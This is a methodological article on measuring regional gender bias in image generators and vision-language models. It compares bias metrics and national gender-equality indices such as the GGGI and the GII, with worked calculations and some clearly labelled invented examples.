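The language of a prompt can also compete with the country it names. Holtermann and colleagues asked seven image generators for people from 171 cultural groups, in 14 languages. For a Hindi prompt asking for "a Nigerian person", they measured whether the picture looked more like the generators' pictures of Nigerians or more like their pictures from Hindi prompts in general:

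SoS = cos(s, e) − cos(l, e)

The vector e represents the picture, s is the average of all pictures of that cultural group, and l is the average of all pictures from prompts in that language. If the picture's similarity is 0.70 to the Nigerian average and 0.75 to the Hindi average, the score is −0.05. A negative score means the language influenced the picture more than the cultural group did.

The average score was negative for six of the seven models, with Stable Diffusion XL lowest at −0.048, and positive only for AltDiffusion, at 0.05. These averages are small on a scale from −1 to 1, and they are not percentages of pictures. All but one of the models showed a strong pull towards the prompt's language in two to six languages. Prompts in those languages often produced culturally stereotyped pictures. The score agreed with the majority judgement of three human annotators for 74% of the images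 where the two could be compared.

The study complicates any test that changes the country and language together, although it doesn't measure gender bias. If a researcher writes "a Nigerian engineer" in Hausa and "an Indian engineer" in Hindi, the pictures may differ mainly because of the languages. Four of the seven models were designed mainly for English, so some of the language effect may come from their failure to understand prompts in other languages.

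### What a correlation would have to hold constant

The choice of languages could create or hide a correlation between measured bias and national equality. Finnish has no grammatical gender, and Finland scores near the top of the Global Gender Gap Index. Arabic has gendered nouns, and most Arabic-speaking countries score low. If masculine nouns raise the measured bias, comparing these two languages will make the model appear less biased where equality is higher. Comparing Farsi with Spanish will have the opposite effect, because Spanish has grammatical gender and Farsi does not, but Spain scores far above Iran. A fair comparison therefore needs equivalent wording in every language, and results for several kinds of wording.

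The model also has to understand the languages about equally well. When Friedrich and colleagues tested MultiFusion in Arabic and Japanese, which it wasn't specifically trained on, its bias scores fell close to the random baseline. But the pictures matched the prompts poorly, and the model sometimes needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. A model can seem fair because it ignores the job in the prompt, much as Stable Diffusion's pictures of Papua New Guineans hardly changed with the activity. Contrastive models have similar problems. In *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models*, which tests whether models understand statements such as "no dog", standard CLIP performed at or below chance in languages with non-Latin scripts. Researchers should first check that the model can recognize each job in each language, and drop the jobs it can't.

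Conditions may differ between languages even when the model is the same. Its developer may have trained it on original captions in French but machine-translated ones in Xhosa. Friedrich and colleagues also warn that closed commercial systems may translate a user's prompt into English before generating an image. In that case, a test in nine languages would partly measure the translation system, and might give similar results for countries with very different levels of gender equality.

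A simple equation shows why these problems are hard to fix after the test:

b = g(language) + β × q(country) + error

Here b is the measured bias and q is the country's gender inequality. The term g covers everything the language contributes, including grammar, comprehension and the model's training. The tracking claim is that β is positive. If each language represents only one country, g and q change together, so the researcher cannot tell which one affected the bias. Adding languages helps only if the researcher can measure the relevant parts of g.

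### Pairs of countries that share a language

Two countries can be compared using prompts in the same language, such as Spain and Guatemala in Spanish or France and Chad in French. Subtracting one country's result from the other's cancels the shared language effect, g, and leaves the difference associated with the countries, plus error.

With invented bias scores, the result could look like this:

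| Language | Less equal country | More equal country | Difference within the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Guatemala: 0.34 | Spain: 0.30 | 0.04 |
| French | Chad: 0.25 | France: 0.21 | 0.04 |

Within each language, bias is higher for the less equal country. The difference between Spanish and French hides this pattern when Chad is compared with Spain: Chad scores far lower on the index, but its bias score is also lower.

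The researcher still needs to tell the model which country is meant. Naming the country in the prompt is easiest, but this brings in outsiders' views of it, and a strong influence from the language could make the two sets of pictures look alike. Local vocabulary can suggest a country without naming it. For example, a prompt about a person who repairs computers can use *ordenadores* for Spain and *computadoras*, the usual word in Guatemala, although *computadoras* also fits much of Latin America. With contrastive models and chat models, the researcher can pair the same Spanish text with photographs from each country. Agreement between these methods would be stronger evidence than a large difference in any one of them.

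One pair of countries is weak evidence, because the less equal country would show more bias about half the time even if equality made no difference. The chance of that happening in all of five independent pairs is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Each country should appear in only one pair, and the pairs should cover several languages, since five Spanish-speaking pairs could all be affected by the same quirk in how the model handles Spanish. Paired countries may also differ in wealth and in how often they appear online, and using the same language doesn't correct for those differences.

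A researcher can also keep the country fixed and change the language. Switzerland, for example, has one gender equality index score but can be tested in German, French and Italian. If bias for Switzerland varies by 0.10 between those languages, a difference of 0.04 between two countries tested in different languages is too small to attribute to gender equality.

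## Choosing a measure of gender bias

After choosing photographs, country names or languages to represent each region, a researcher must decide what counts as bias. The main measures compare association scores, search results, generated images or errors. A model can look heavily biased on one measure and unbiased on another, so the choice of measure can determine which region appears most biased.

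### Overall gap and stereotype gap

With a contrastive model, researchers often compare photographs with two lists of words, such as male-typed jobs ("mechanic") and female-typed jobs ("librarian"). Averaging the association scores gives four numbers: men's photographs with male-typed words (a), men's with female-typed words (b), women's with male-typed words (c) and women's with female-typed words (d). Two different gaps follow from them:

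overall gap = (a + b) − (c + d)

stereotype gap = (a − b) − (c − d)

In this invented example, each gap is zero where the other is large.

| Region | a | b | c | d | Overall gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |

In region A, the model links men with mechanics and women with librarians, but men's and women's photographs match the jobs equally well overall. In region B, men's photographs match every job better than women's do, but the model doesn't link either gender more strongly with its stereotypical jobs. Region B is therefore more biased when measured by the overall gap, and region A is more biased when measured by the stereotype gap.

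An overall gap may mean that the model associates men with work in general, which is a real bias, or only that the men's photographs are sharper portraits that fit any caption better. The stereotype gap removes anything that raises all of a photograph's scores equally, but for the same reason it cannot detect that a model matches women poorly with every job. Some researchers also take the absolute value, which discards the direction of the gap. Mandal and colleagues compared the absolute value of an overall gap with the Global Gender Gap Index.

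The stereotype gap also depends on who decides which words are male-typed. A job such as hairdressing can be female-typed in the United States but not in India, so a gap calculated for Indian photographs with an American word list partly measures how far the model applies American stereotypes to India.

To compare models whose scores have different ranges, researchers often divide the stereotype gap by the spread of the scores. For each photograph, they subtract its average score with female-typed words from its average with male-typed words. Then they calculate:

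d = (men's average difference − women's average difference) / standard deviation over all photographs

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) traces this test to 2017 work on word vectors by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, and gives the usual reading of d, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) applies the test to CLIP-type models, and *T2IAT* (2023) adapts it to generated images. Because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a region with more uniform photographs will seem more biased even if the gap is the same. For example, a gap of 0.04 gives d = 0.8 where the standard deviation is 0.05, and d = 0.4 where it is 0.10.

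### What a search returns

Association scores don't measure how many women will appear in a search. To measure that, researchers give the model a gender-neutral query, such as "the doctor and their patient", and take the K best matches from a set with equal numbers of women and men.

Bias@K = (men in the top K − women in the top K) / K

MaxSkew@K = ln(share of the more common gender in the top K / 0.5)

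If seven of the top ten results for "doctor" are men, Bias@10 is 0.4 and MaxSkew@10 is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. An even split gives zero on both.

Averaging Bias@K across jobs can cancel out opposite stereotypes. If there are nine men among the top ten results for engineers and one man among the top ten for nurses, the scores are +0.8 and −0.8, which average zero. MaxSkew is 0.59 for both jobs, so its average still reflects the imbalance, but it doesn't show which gender is over-represented.

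MaxSkew also can't fall below zero, so chance alone produces a positive score. Hall and colleagues had 20 two-person photographs for each job, balanced by the worker's gender. Picking five of them at random would give an average MaxSkew@5 of about 0.28. The six contrastive models scored between 0.27 and 0.33, which is little evidence of bias. CLIP's average Bias@10 of 0.16 over 23 jobs is stronger evidence of bias, because random picks would usually average within 0.1 of zero.

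### Counting women in generated images

For image generators, the simplest measure is the share of women, compared with some benchmark:

bias = women / (women + men) − benchmark

Suppose 100 generated images of engineers show 30 women, 50 men and 20 people whose gender is unclear. Without the unclear images, the share of women is 37.5%, or 12.5 percentage points below an even split. The true share could be from 30% to 50%, depending on how a viewer would read the other 20. Leaving out the unclear images can distort a regional comparison if helmets, masks or veils are more common in the images of one region.

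The choice of benchmark can change whether a model appears to underrepresent or overrepresent women. If women make up 37.5% of the engineers it depicts, they are underrepresented compared with an even split, but overrepresented if women hold 20% of engineering jobs in the country. The share of women also does not capture how the model depicts people. A generator that produced equal numbers of women and men but sexualized only the women would score as balanced.

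### Errors with "his" and "her"

Another measure is whether a model makes more mistakes about one gender, for instance when it chooses between "his" and "her" in the test by Hall and colleagues.

accuracy gap = accuracy on men − accuracy on women

The accuracy gap between men and women should be reported with overall accuracy, because a model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A model that gets 90% of men and 80% of women right has a gap of 0.10, but so does one that gets 55% and 45% right, which is no better than guessing overall. A model that answers by coin flip has no gap on average, and one that always answers "his" has the largest possible gap, 1. When a photograph showed two people of different perceived genders, CLIP was right only 36% of the time.

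On all two-person photographs, CLIP's gap was −0.27, meaning it was more accurate on women, yet its search results favoured men. A test by Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, may help explain why. They ran CLIP on photographs from 81 countries and areas, whose subjects had reported their own pronouns. The probability that CLIP gave a gender-neutral label was 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". If CLIP treats a man as the default person, a neutral query will tend to return men, while photographs of women will match "her" more distinctly. The same association could then produce both results, although the accuracy gap alone looks like a bias against men.

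Researchers can also compare a chat model's answers to questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?":

YGap = share of men's photographs answered "yes" − share of women's photographs answered "yes"

If the model answers "yes" for 40% of men and 35% of women, the YGap is 0.05. Unlike an accuracy gap, the YGap can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, but it can't show whether the model is responding to the person or to the background, such as a classroom.

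### When the background changes the score

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tested how much such surroundings matter by training classifiers on four common sets of photographs to guess a person's gender from incidental features alone. With equal numbers of women and men, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers given a list of the objects in the picture were right 71–81% of the time, and those given the background with the person blacked out were right 58–66% of the time. Those given a tiny version of the image that kept little more than its colours were right 56–68% of the time.

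They then altered these features and measured bias again, reporting the relative change:

change = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|

Slightly blurring the background changed the MaxSkew of CLIP-type models by 4% to 43%, depending on the model and the photographs. Hiding 10% of the objects changed it by 3% to 22%. Some chat models were far more sensitive. A slight blur changed the YGap of LLaVA-OneVision by 166% on one set of photographs, and hiding objects in another set moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased chat model to the second most biased. Lighting was only weakly related to gender, and changing it usually had little effect. In a separate check, the alterations did not affect how human viewers recognized gender.

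The largest percentages can exaggerate the problem. A YGap that rises from 0.010 to 0.027 has grown by 170% but is still small. Hirota and colleagues excluded only cases where the original gap was below 0.005. The changed rankings and the results for CLIP are better evidence that the scores depend on more than gender.

Photographs from different regions differ in these features. A setting that is more common in one region's pictures of women can widen the measured gap there, even if the person in the picture has no effect on the model's output, as in the earlier wedding example.

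Xiang and colleagues found a comparable problem with skin tone. Person-detection software worked better on darker-skinned people in the team's own photographs, but better on lighter-skinned people in an older collection. For one detector, the difference in the team's photographs was no longer significant when they compared only pictures showing most of the body. They also found that CLIP was more likely to label a scene as rural when the person in it was of African or Asian ancestry, so the model's response to a background may depend on who is in front of it.

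### Rankings that change with the photographs

Even within a single collection, the choice of photographs can change which model looks most biased. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) compared 29 CLIP models on a set of web images and on five groups within it, such as sports or music. They measured the difference in how well each model found the right captions for pictures of women and pictures of men. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

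They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The overall ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked photographs, but at only −0.01 with the ranking on sports photographs and −0.12 with the ranking on guitar photographs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a group could contain as few as 100 or so images. But a regional test with a similar number of photographs per region would have the same problem. A region whose search results contain many sports pictures might also rank differently for that reason alone.

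Ramos and colleagues also built captioning and question-answering models on top of the 29 CLIP models and found no consistent relationship between the bias of a CLIP model and the bias of the models built on it. A regional pattern in CLIP may therefore disappear in a chat model that uses CLIP to read images.

The direction of bias can also change between datasets, but the three reversals in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* are weaker evidence than they seem. The smaller of its two datasets had 119 photographs of each gender, and all three models had a gap of 0.84 percentage points on it, equivalent to one photograph.

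The same study found much larger differences between tasks. Phi-3.5-vision's error rates for men and women differed by 0.09 points when it wrote captions. When it had to choose between "his" and "her" for a single person, they differed by 13 points, with more errors on men. MiniCPM had the same small gap on captions and a 28-point gap on pronouns, with more errors on women. The scoring explains part of the difference between tasks, because a caption that said "a person" counted as correct, so a model could avoid a caption gap by never mentioning gender.

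### Neutral answers and internal signals

A model that avoids gendered words may still hold gendered associations. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four chat models more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost always gave neutral descriptions when asked what the person was doing, but all four called 88–97% of the hairdressers male when asked to guess "male" or "female".

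The researchers also measured what the models encoded internally. A chat model turns each patch of an image into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. At each layer, they found the 20 closest words from a list of male and female terms, and averaged them:

internal score = (female words − male words) / 20

With 13 female words and 7 male ones, the score is 0.3. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply before the output, and the models mostly answered "male". Adding a female direction to the internal vectors changed a male answer to female, but adding a random vector did not. This suggests the internal signal can influence the answer.

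Clothing colour changed the signal too. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. If nurses wear different colours in two countries, an internal measure could differ between them even if the model treats women's faces the same way in both.

A regional study should use a measure close to the harm it is investigating. Users see a model's captions and answers, but scores computed from its internal vectors matter more when another system, such as an image search or a hiring tool, reuses those vectors. If the model answers an open question with "a person" for every country, measured bias will be zero everywhere, leaving no variation to compare with an equality index.

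### Gender classifiers that make more mistakes in some regions

Counting women in thousands of images usually requires automatic classification, and the classifier may be less accurate in some regions than in others. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested five systems on 6,579 photographs of cricketers. They grouped Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies as the Global South. All five systems classified at least 97% of the men correctly in both groups, but their accuracy on women varied much more.

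| System | Women, Global North | Women, Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Face++ | 89.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepFace | 76.0% | 26.3% |
| Libfaceid | 30.3% | 15.2% |

Errors like these can create an apparent regional difference in bias where none exists. Suppose an image generator produces 50% women for both groups of countries, and Face++ labels the images with the same accuracy it had on the cricketers. The measured share of women would be about 45% for the Global North and 31% for the Global South. The generator would appear to under-represent women more in the South, although the classifier's errors caused the entire 14-point difference.

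Cricketers are not typical of the people in generated images, and the systems may have improved since. On a separate set of Indian faces, Azure classified everyone correctly and Amazon 98.6%, so the errors depend on the kind of photograph as well as the region. A researcher therefore needs to have people label a sample of the study's own images from each region. If the classifier assigns every image to one gender or the other, the measured share can then be corrected:

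corrected share = (measured share + accuracy on men − 1) / (accuracy on women + accuracy on men − 1)

For the Global South in the example, this gives (0.308 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.613 + 0.998 − 1), or 50%. Using several classifiers and sending their disagreements to human annotators also helps. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), Microsoft's system misclassified or failed to classify 440 photographs of African-American men, but two other classifiers both failed on only 169 of them.

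### Checks before comparing regions

A regional ranking is more credible if it holds on two measures of different kinds, such as the stereotype gap and the accuracy gap. Bias@K and MaxSkew are not different enough for this purpose, because both are calculated from the same search results.

Each region's score also needs a margin of error. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws a new sample of photographs from the region's own set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Suppose one region has a gap of 0.030, give or take 0.012, and another has 0.045, give or take 0.025. The difference is 0.015, give or take about 0.028, so the researcher cannot tell which region has the larger gap. Resampling the words as well shows whether the result depends on a few unusual jobs. The intervals also need checking. Konavoor and colleagues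 used this method but published a score of 1.180 for domestic labour with an interval of "0.097 to 0.080", which cannot be right because it excludes the score.

Shuffling the gender labels shows how much apparent bias chance would produce. Konavoor and colleagues found an average absolute gap of 0.42 for one CLIP model with the real labels and 0.21 with shuffled ones. Half the raw figure could therefore arise without any link to gender. Each region needs its own shuffled baseline, because absolute gaps tend to be larger in small samples, and a region with few photographs can look more biased for that reason alone. Very small tests can also mislead. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports "significant" biases in an untrained model on a test that normally uses fewer than ten images per concept.

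Shuffling cannot reveal whether the background or the woman caused a gap, since both are in the same photograph. For that, the researcher can blur the backgrounds and hide some objects in every region's photographs, have people confirm that gender is still recognizable, and check whether the regions keep their order. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting this sensitivity next to the bias score. They also suggest combining the two:

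combined score = bias × (1 + α × sensitivity)

Here α sets how heavily to penalize instability. They consider a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 and 50%. But with α = 1 the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the second model scores better, and the order reverses only when α exceeds 2. Reporting bias and sensitivity separately for each region is safer.

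## Choosing an index of national gender equality

To test whether a model's bias tracks gender equality, a researcher needs a score for each in every country studied. Mandal and colleagues used the Global Gender Gap Index (GGGI), which combines work, schooling, health and political power, little of which is visible in a photograph. Other indices combine different measures and sometimes rank the same countries in the opposite order, so a model's bias could appear to track gender equality on one index but not on another.

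The World Economic Forum published the latest edition of the GGGI on 16 September 2026. *20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing* (Gibson, 2026) reports that this edition covers 145 economies. It puts the global gender gap at 69.2% closed, a score of 0.692. Iceland leads with 93%.

### From 14 ratios to one score

The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) explains in full how its index is calculated. The index has 14 indicators in four subindexes, and each indicator has a fixed weight within its subindex.

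| Subindex | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Economy | Equal pay for similar work 0.310, estimated earned income 0.221, labour-force participation 0.199, senior officials and managers 0.149, professional and technical workers 0.121 |
| Education | Primary enrolment 0.459, secondary enrolment 0.230, literacy 0.191, university-level enrolment 0.121 |
| Health | Sex ratio at birth 0.693, healthy life expectancy 0.307 |
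| Politics | Years with a female head of state or government 0.443, women in parliament 0.310, women ministers 0.247 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the women's figure by the men's. If women are 20% of ministers, the ratio is 20/80 = 0.25.
2. Lower any ratio above 1 to 1. The two health indicators have their own limits, 0.944 for the sex ratio at birth and 1.06 for healthy life expectancy, because slightly more boys than girls are born and women tend to live longer.
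3. Take the weighted average of the ratios in each subindex.
4. Take the plain average of the four subindexes.

The Forum set the weights using 2006 data. It divided 0.01 by each indicator's standard deviation across countries, then scaled the results to add up to 1, so indicators on which countries differed less get larger weights.

In the 2025 edition, women held 26.67% of the seats in parliament in Barbados and 31.25% of ministries, and had led the country for about 10 of the past 50 years. The ratios are 0.364, 0.455 and 0.251, so the political score is:

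0.310 × 0.364 + 0.247 × 0.455 + 0.443 × 0.251 = 0.336

Barbados scored 0.848 for the economy, 0.994 for education and 0.965 for health. The average of these and its politics score is 0.786, which put it 15th of 148 economies, up from 31st a year earlier. The rise came entirely from politics, because its economic score was unchanged and its education and health scores fell slightly.

### Why politics moves the ranking

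The four subindexes count equally in the average, but countries differ far more on some than on others. The World Economic Forum gives these figures for 2025. The last column shows how much the overall score would rise if a country went from the lowest score to the highest on that subindex alone.

| Subindex | Global average | Lowest | Highest | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 96.2% | 93.4% | 98.0% | 1.1 points |
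| Education | 95.1% | 64.9% | 100% | 8.8 points |
| Economy | 61.0% | 31.3% | 87.3% | 14.0 points |
| Politics | 22.9% | 0.6% | 95.4% | 23.7 points |

Years with a female head of state or government make up 11% of the overall index (0.443 / 4), while the two indicators of who does which job together make up less than 7%. If women had led Barbados for 15 of the past 50 years instead of 10, its overall score would have been about 2 points higher, enough to lift it from 15th to 9th without any change in the share of women among its engineers or nurses.

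Bangladesh is an extreme example. In 2025 it rose from 99th to 24th overall, although it ranked 141st on the economic subindex and women held only 7% of senior official and managerial jobs. Its political score was the third highest because women had led the country for about 31 of the past 50 years. The index also had no figure for women in parliament. It appears to have shared that indicator's weight between the other two political indicators, since doing so reproduces the published political score of 0.72. This gave Bangladesh a higher score than it would have had with women in less than 42% of the seats. With women in 20% of the seats, its overall score would have fallen from 0.775 to 0.738, just above that of Belarus, which ranked 54th.

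An image test that used the overall index would treat Bangladesh as one of the more equal countries. If a model's pictures of Bangladesh showed few women at work, they would count as evidence that the model's bias does not track national gender equality, even though they might match the country's labour market well.

### What the ratios leave out

The GGGI measures gaps between women and men, regardless of how well off either group is. A country where half of all girls and half of all boys go to secondary school gets the same score for secondary enrolment as one where all of them do. This makes the index suitable for comparison with gender bias, which is also a difference between women and men.

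Because scores are capped at 1, the index does not register men's disadvantages. In Bahrain, the university-level enrolment rate is 84% for women and 39% for men, but the country's score for enrolment at this level is 1.000, the same as if the rates were equal. Women were more likely than men to enrol at this level in 109 of the 148 economies in 2025. A bias measure that can show a skew towards either women or men, such as the share of women in generated images, therefore does not match the scale of the index. For example, if 70% of the students in a model's images of Bahrain were women, no GGGI score could correspond to that result.

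Some of the economic data is also less precise than the three-decimal scores suggest. The indicator with the largest weight, equal pay for similar work, comes from a survey that asks business executives how women's wages compare with men's in their country. For earned income, the Forum assumes that women earn 75% of what men do where it has no wage data. In 2025, Albania ranked first on equal pay and 16th on the economic subindex, but 111th on women's share of senior jobs, which was 23.5%.

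A country needs data on at least 12 of the 14 indicators to be in the index, so its score can lack the indicators that matter for a particular test. Bahrain's economic score of 0.656, for example, includes neither of the job indicators. The 2025 edition has no score for some countries, including Afghanistan, Iraq, Russia, Yemen and Venezuela. Venezuela had the highest sexualization score in Ghosh and Caliskan's test of Stable Diffusion, but a correlation between those scores and the 2025 index would have to exclude it.

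### The Gender Inequality Index

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) builds its Gender Inequality Index (GII) from five indicators in three dimensions, as UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) show. Reproductive health covers maternal mortality and births to adolescents. Empowerment covers seats in parliament and secondary education, and the labour market dimension covers participation in the workforce. The calculation starts with one average for women and one for men:

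G_w = ∛( √(10/M × 1/B) × √(P_w × S_w) × L_w )

G_m = ∛( 1 × √(P_m × S_m) × L_m )

M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 births, with anything below 10 counted as 10, and B is the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19. P is the share of parliamentary seats, S the share of adults with some secondary education and L the share in the labour force. The index is then:

GII = 1 − H / A

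H is the harmonic mean of G_w and G_m, 2 / (1/G_w + 1/G_m), which is low if either is low. For A, UNDP first averages the values for women and men within each dimension, then takes the geometric mean of the three results. UNDP (2019) interprets the final score as the combined loss of achievement due to gender inequality.

In 2023, for example, Oman had 17 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and 6 births per 1,000 adolescents. Women held 10.2% of parliamentary seats. Some secondary education had reached 93.3% of women and 98.7% of men, and 39.9% of women and 86.5% of men were in the labour force. These figures give G_w = 0.338 and G_m = 0.934, then H = 0.4961 and A = 0.6377, so the GII is 0.222.

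Men have no equivalent of maternal mortality, so the formula for the Gender Inequality Index (GII) sets their health value to 1. The GII therefore mixes gaps between women and men with the level of women's health. A poor country with weak hospitals will tend to score as less equal even if women and men there have the same jobs and schooling. This makes the GII a riskier choice for testing whether model bias tracks gender equality, because poor countries may also have fewer photographs online, and a correlation could reflect poverty instead.

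The GII is also very sensitive to parliaments with no women. Its formula multiplies the indicators, so a zero in one would make the others irrelevant. UNDP (2014) describes replacing zero with 0.1% and acknowledges that a country's rank depends on the value chosen. Oman's 10.2% covers both chambers of its parliament. Its lower house, the only one the GGGI counts, had no women in 2025. If the GII also counted only the lower house, Oman's score would be about 0.55 with a replacement value of 0.1% and about 0.39 with 1%.

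### Countries that change places

The two indices largely agree about the most equal countries. Norway was third on the 2025 GGGI and second on the GII for 2023, which UNDP published in 2025. Lower in the rankings, they can put countries in opposite orders. The table combines the World Economic Forum's scores with the GII values in UNDP's *Statistical Annex* (2025). Iceland's GII comes from UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), and Türkiye's GGGI rank comes from *Dünya Ekonomik Forumu* (2026), an article by the Turkish news outlet bianet.

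| Country | GGGI 2025 (higher is more equal) | GGGI rank | GII 2023 (lower is more equal) | GII rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 92.6% | 1 | 0.024 | 7 |
| Georgia | 72.9% | 63 | 0.257 | 66 |
| Oman | 63.7% | 130–136 | 0.222 | 57 |
| Türkiye | about 63% | 135 | 0.227 | 59 |

Georgia is far more equal than Oman or Türkiye on the GGGI, but less equal than both on the GII. Differences in health explain much of the reversal. Georgia had 28 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and 21 births per 1,000 adolescents, compared with 17 and 6 in Oman. If only these two figures were changed to match Oman's, Georgia's GII would be about 0.13, much more equal than Oman's. Georgia has a much smaller gender gap in work, which is closer to what image tests measure. In Georgia, 54% of women and 70% of men are in the labour force, compared with 40% and 87% in Oman.

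If a model shows more bias for Oman and Türkiye than for Georgia, it shows more bias for the countries that are less equal according to the GGGI but more equal according to the GII.

Parts of the same index can also give conflicting results, which matters for studies that group photographs by region. These are the World Economic Forum's 2025 population-weighted scores for six of its eight regions.

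| Region | Overall | Economy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 75.8% | 76.1% | 29.7% |
| Europe | 75.1% | 68.4% | 35.4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 74.5% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
| Central Asia | 69.8% | 71.2% | 11.6% |
| Eastern Asia and the Pacific | 69.4% | 71.6% | 15.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 68.0% | 67.5% | 22.2% |

Latin America ranks third of the eight regions on the overall score but sixth on the economic score. Southern Asia and the Middle East and Northern Africa are the bottom two on both. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.69 across all eight regions but falls to 0.31 without the bottom two, so a regional test that depends on the order of the other six could easily produce different results depending on which score is used.

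### Attitudes, laws and men's disadvantages

The GGGI and the GII mostly measure outcomes, such as who has a job or a seat in parliament, while UNDP's Gender Social Norms Index measures attitudes. It uses answers to World Values Survey questions, such as whether men make better political leaders or business executives than women, to calculate the share of people who show a bias against women in politics, education, work or physical integrity. These questions are closer than a pay ratio to the associations that researchers look for in models. However, the 2023 edition covers only about 80 countries and territories, a little over half as many as the GGGI.

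Other indices score laws. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* gives legal protections for women's economic participation an average of 67.9 out of 100, with lower scores for enforcement and supporting systems, according to GHWCC's *Global Progress and Gaps in Women's Economic Rights* (2026), a summary from a women's business chamber. Legal scores are a weak match for image tests because a parliament can change a law in a day, but a model trained on the previous twenty years' photographs would reflect the new law only after people's lives, and then their pictures, had changed.

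The psychologists Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary object to the GGGI for a different reason. They argue that an index of gender inequality should also measure the ways men are worse off. Their Basic Index of Gender Inequality, published in 2019, compares women and men on basic education, healthy life expectancy and satisfaction with life, and can show either sex at a disadvantage. Men were at a disadvantage in 91 of the 134 countries studied, and women in 43.

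Their criticism of the limit at 1 is sound, and it matters for any bias measure that can favour either gender. But opposite disadvantages can cancel out in their index, so a country where girls get less schooling and men die earlier may score close to parity. The index also leaves out work and politics, the areas where women are furthest behind according to the GGGI, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether a model shows women as engineers or ministers.

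### What could show up in a picture

None of these indices measures how photographs, advertisements or captions depict women, so a researcher has to consider which of the conditions they do measure could plausibly affect the pictures people take and post.

The GGGI's economic subindex is the closest match for bias about jobs, but 53% of its weight is equal pay and earned income, which photographs don't show. The two job indicators make up only 27%, and they use very broad groups. "Professional and technical workers" includes both engineers and nurses, so a country with 100 male engineers and 100 female nurses would score 1, meaning perfect parity, even though a model that learned from photographs of these workers would have a large stereotype gap.

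This problem appears in figures that the World Economic Forum publishes alongside the index but doesn't count towards the score. Belarus ranked 9th on the economic subindex in 2025, and Bangladesh 141st. In Belarus, 46% of male graduates but only 11% of female graduates had studied engineering, manufacturing or construction. In Bangladesh, the shares were 1.0% of men and 2.2% of women. Combined with the rates for all graduates, these figures imply that women were about 21% of the graduates in these fields in Belarus and 46% in Bangladesh. Not all graduates become working engineers, and women hold only 20% of professional and technical jobs in Bangladesh. Still, a model that accurately depicted new engineering graduates would show a smaller share of women for Belarus than for Bangladesh, even though Belarus ranks higher.

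The best match depends on the bias that the researcher is testing:

| Bias in the model | Closest national measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shows managers as men | GGGI indicator for senior officials and managers | Also counts legislators, and some countries have no data |
| Shows engineers as men and nurses as women | Statistics for each job, or graduates by field | Not part of the GGGI or GII score |
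| Shows politicians as men | GGGI indicators for parliament and ministers | The full political subindex adds 50 years of leaders |
| Links men with power or leadership | Gender Social Norms Index | Fewer countries, and residents' views may differ from what outsiders write |
| Sexualizes women | None of these indices | A high or low score has no clear meaning for this bias |

The overall GGGI fits none of these well. It is more useful for a broad question, such as whether the people most affected by biased models live in countries where women already have less power. Even then, one national score does not show differences within a country.

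### Choosing before seeing the results

A researcher who compares a model's bias with many indices and reports the best match will often be reporting a coincidence. The GGGI, its four subindexes, the GII, the norms index and the Basic Index of Gender Inequality allow eight comparisons. If the indices were independent and the model's bias were unrelated to any of them, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The indices overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

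The safest approach is to name the bias, then choose the single indicator or subindex closest to it, and write both down before running the model. The researcher should also commit to reporting the comparisons with the overall GGGI and the GII, whatever the results. It would be coherent to find that bias about managers rises as women's share of managerial jobs falls but has no relation to the GII. If the bias correlates only with the health subindex, on which all countries are within 5 points of each other, chance is a more likely explanation.

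Researchers also need to choose the index's year in advance. The World Economic Forum and Gibson report that Kenya fell more than 20 places on the GGGI in 2025 and rose 33 in 2026. Neither change could have affected photographs that a model had already learned from. An edition from around the time the developers collected the training images makes more sense than the newest one. Mandal and colleagues used the 2022 scores for CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Averaging several editions would reduce the effect of an election or a missing figure.

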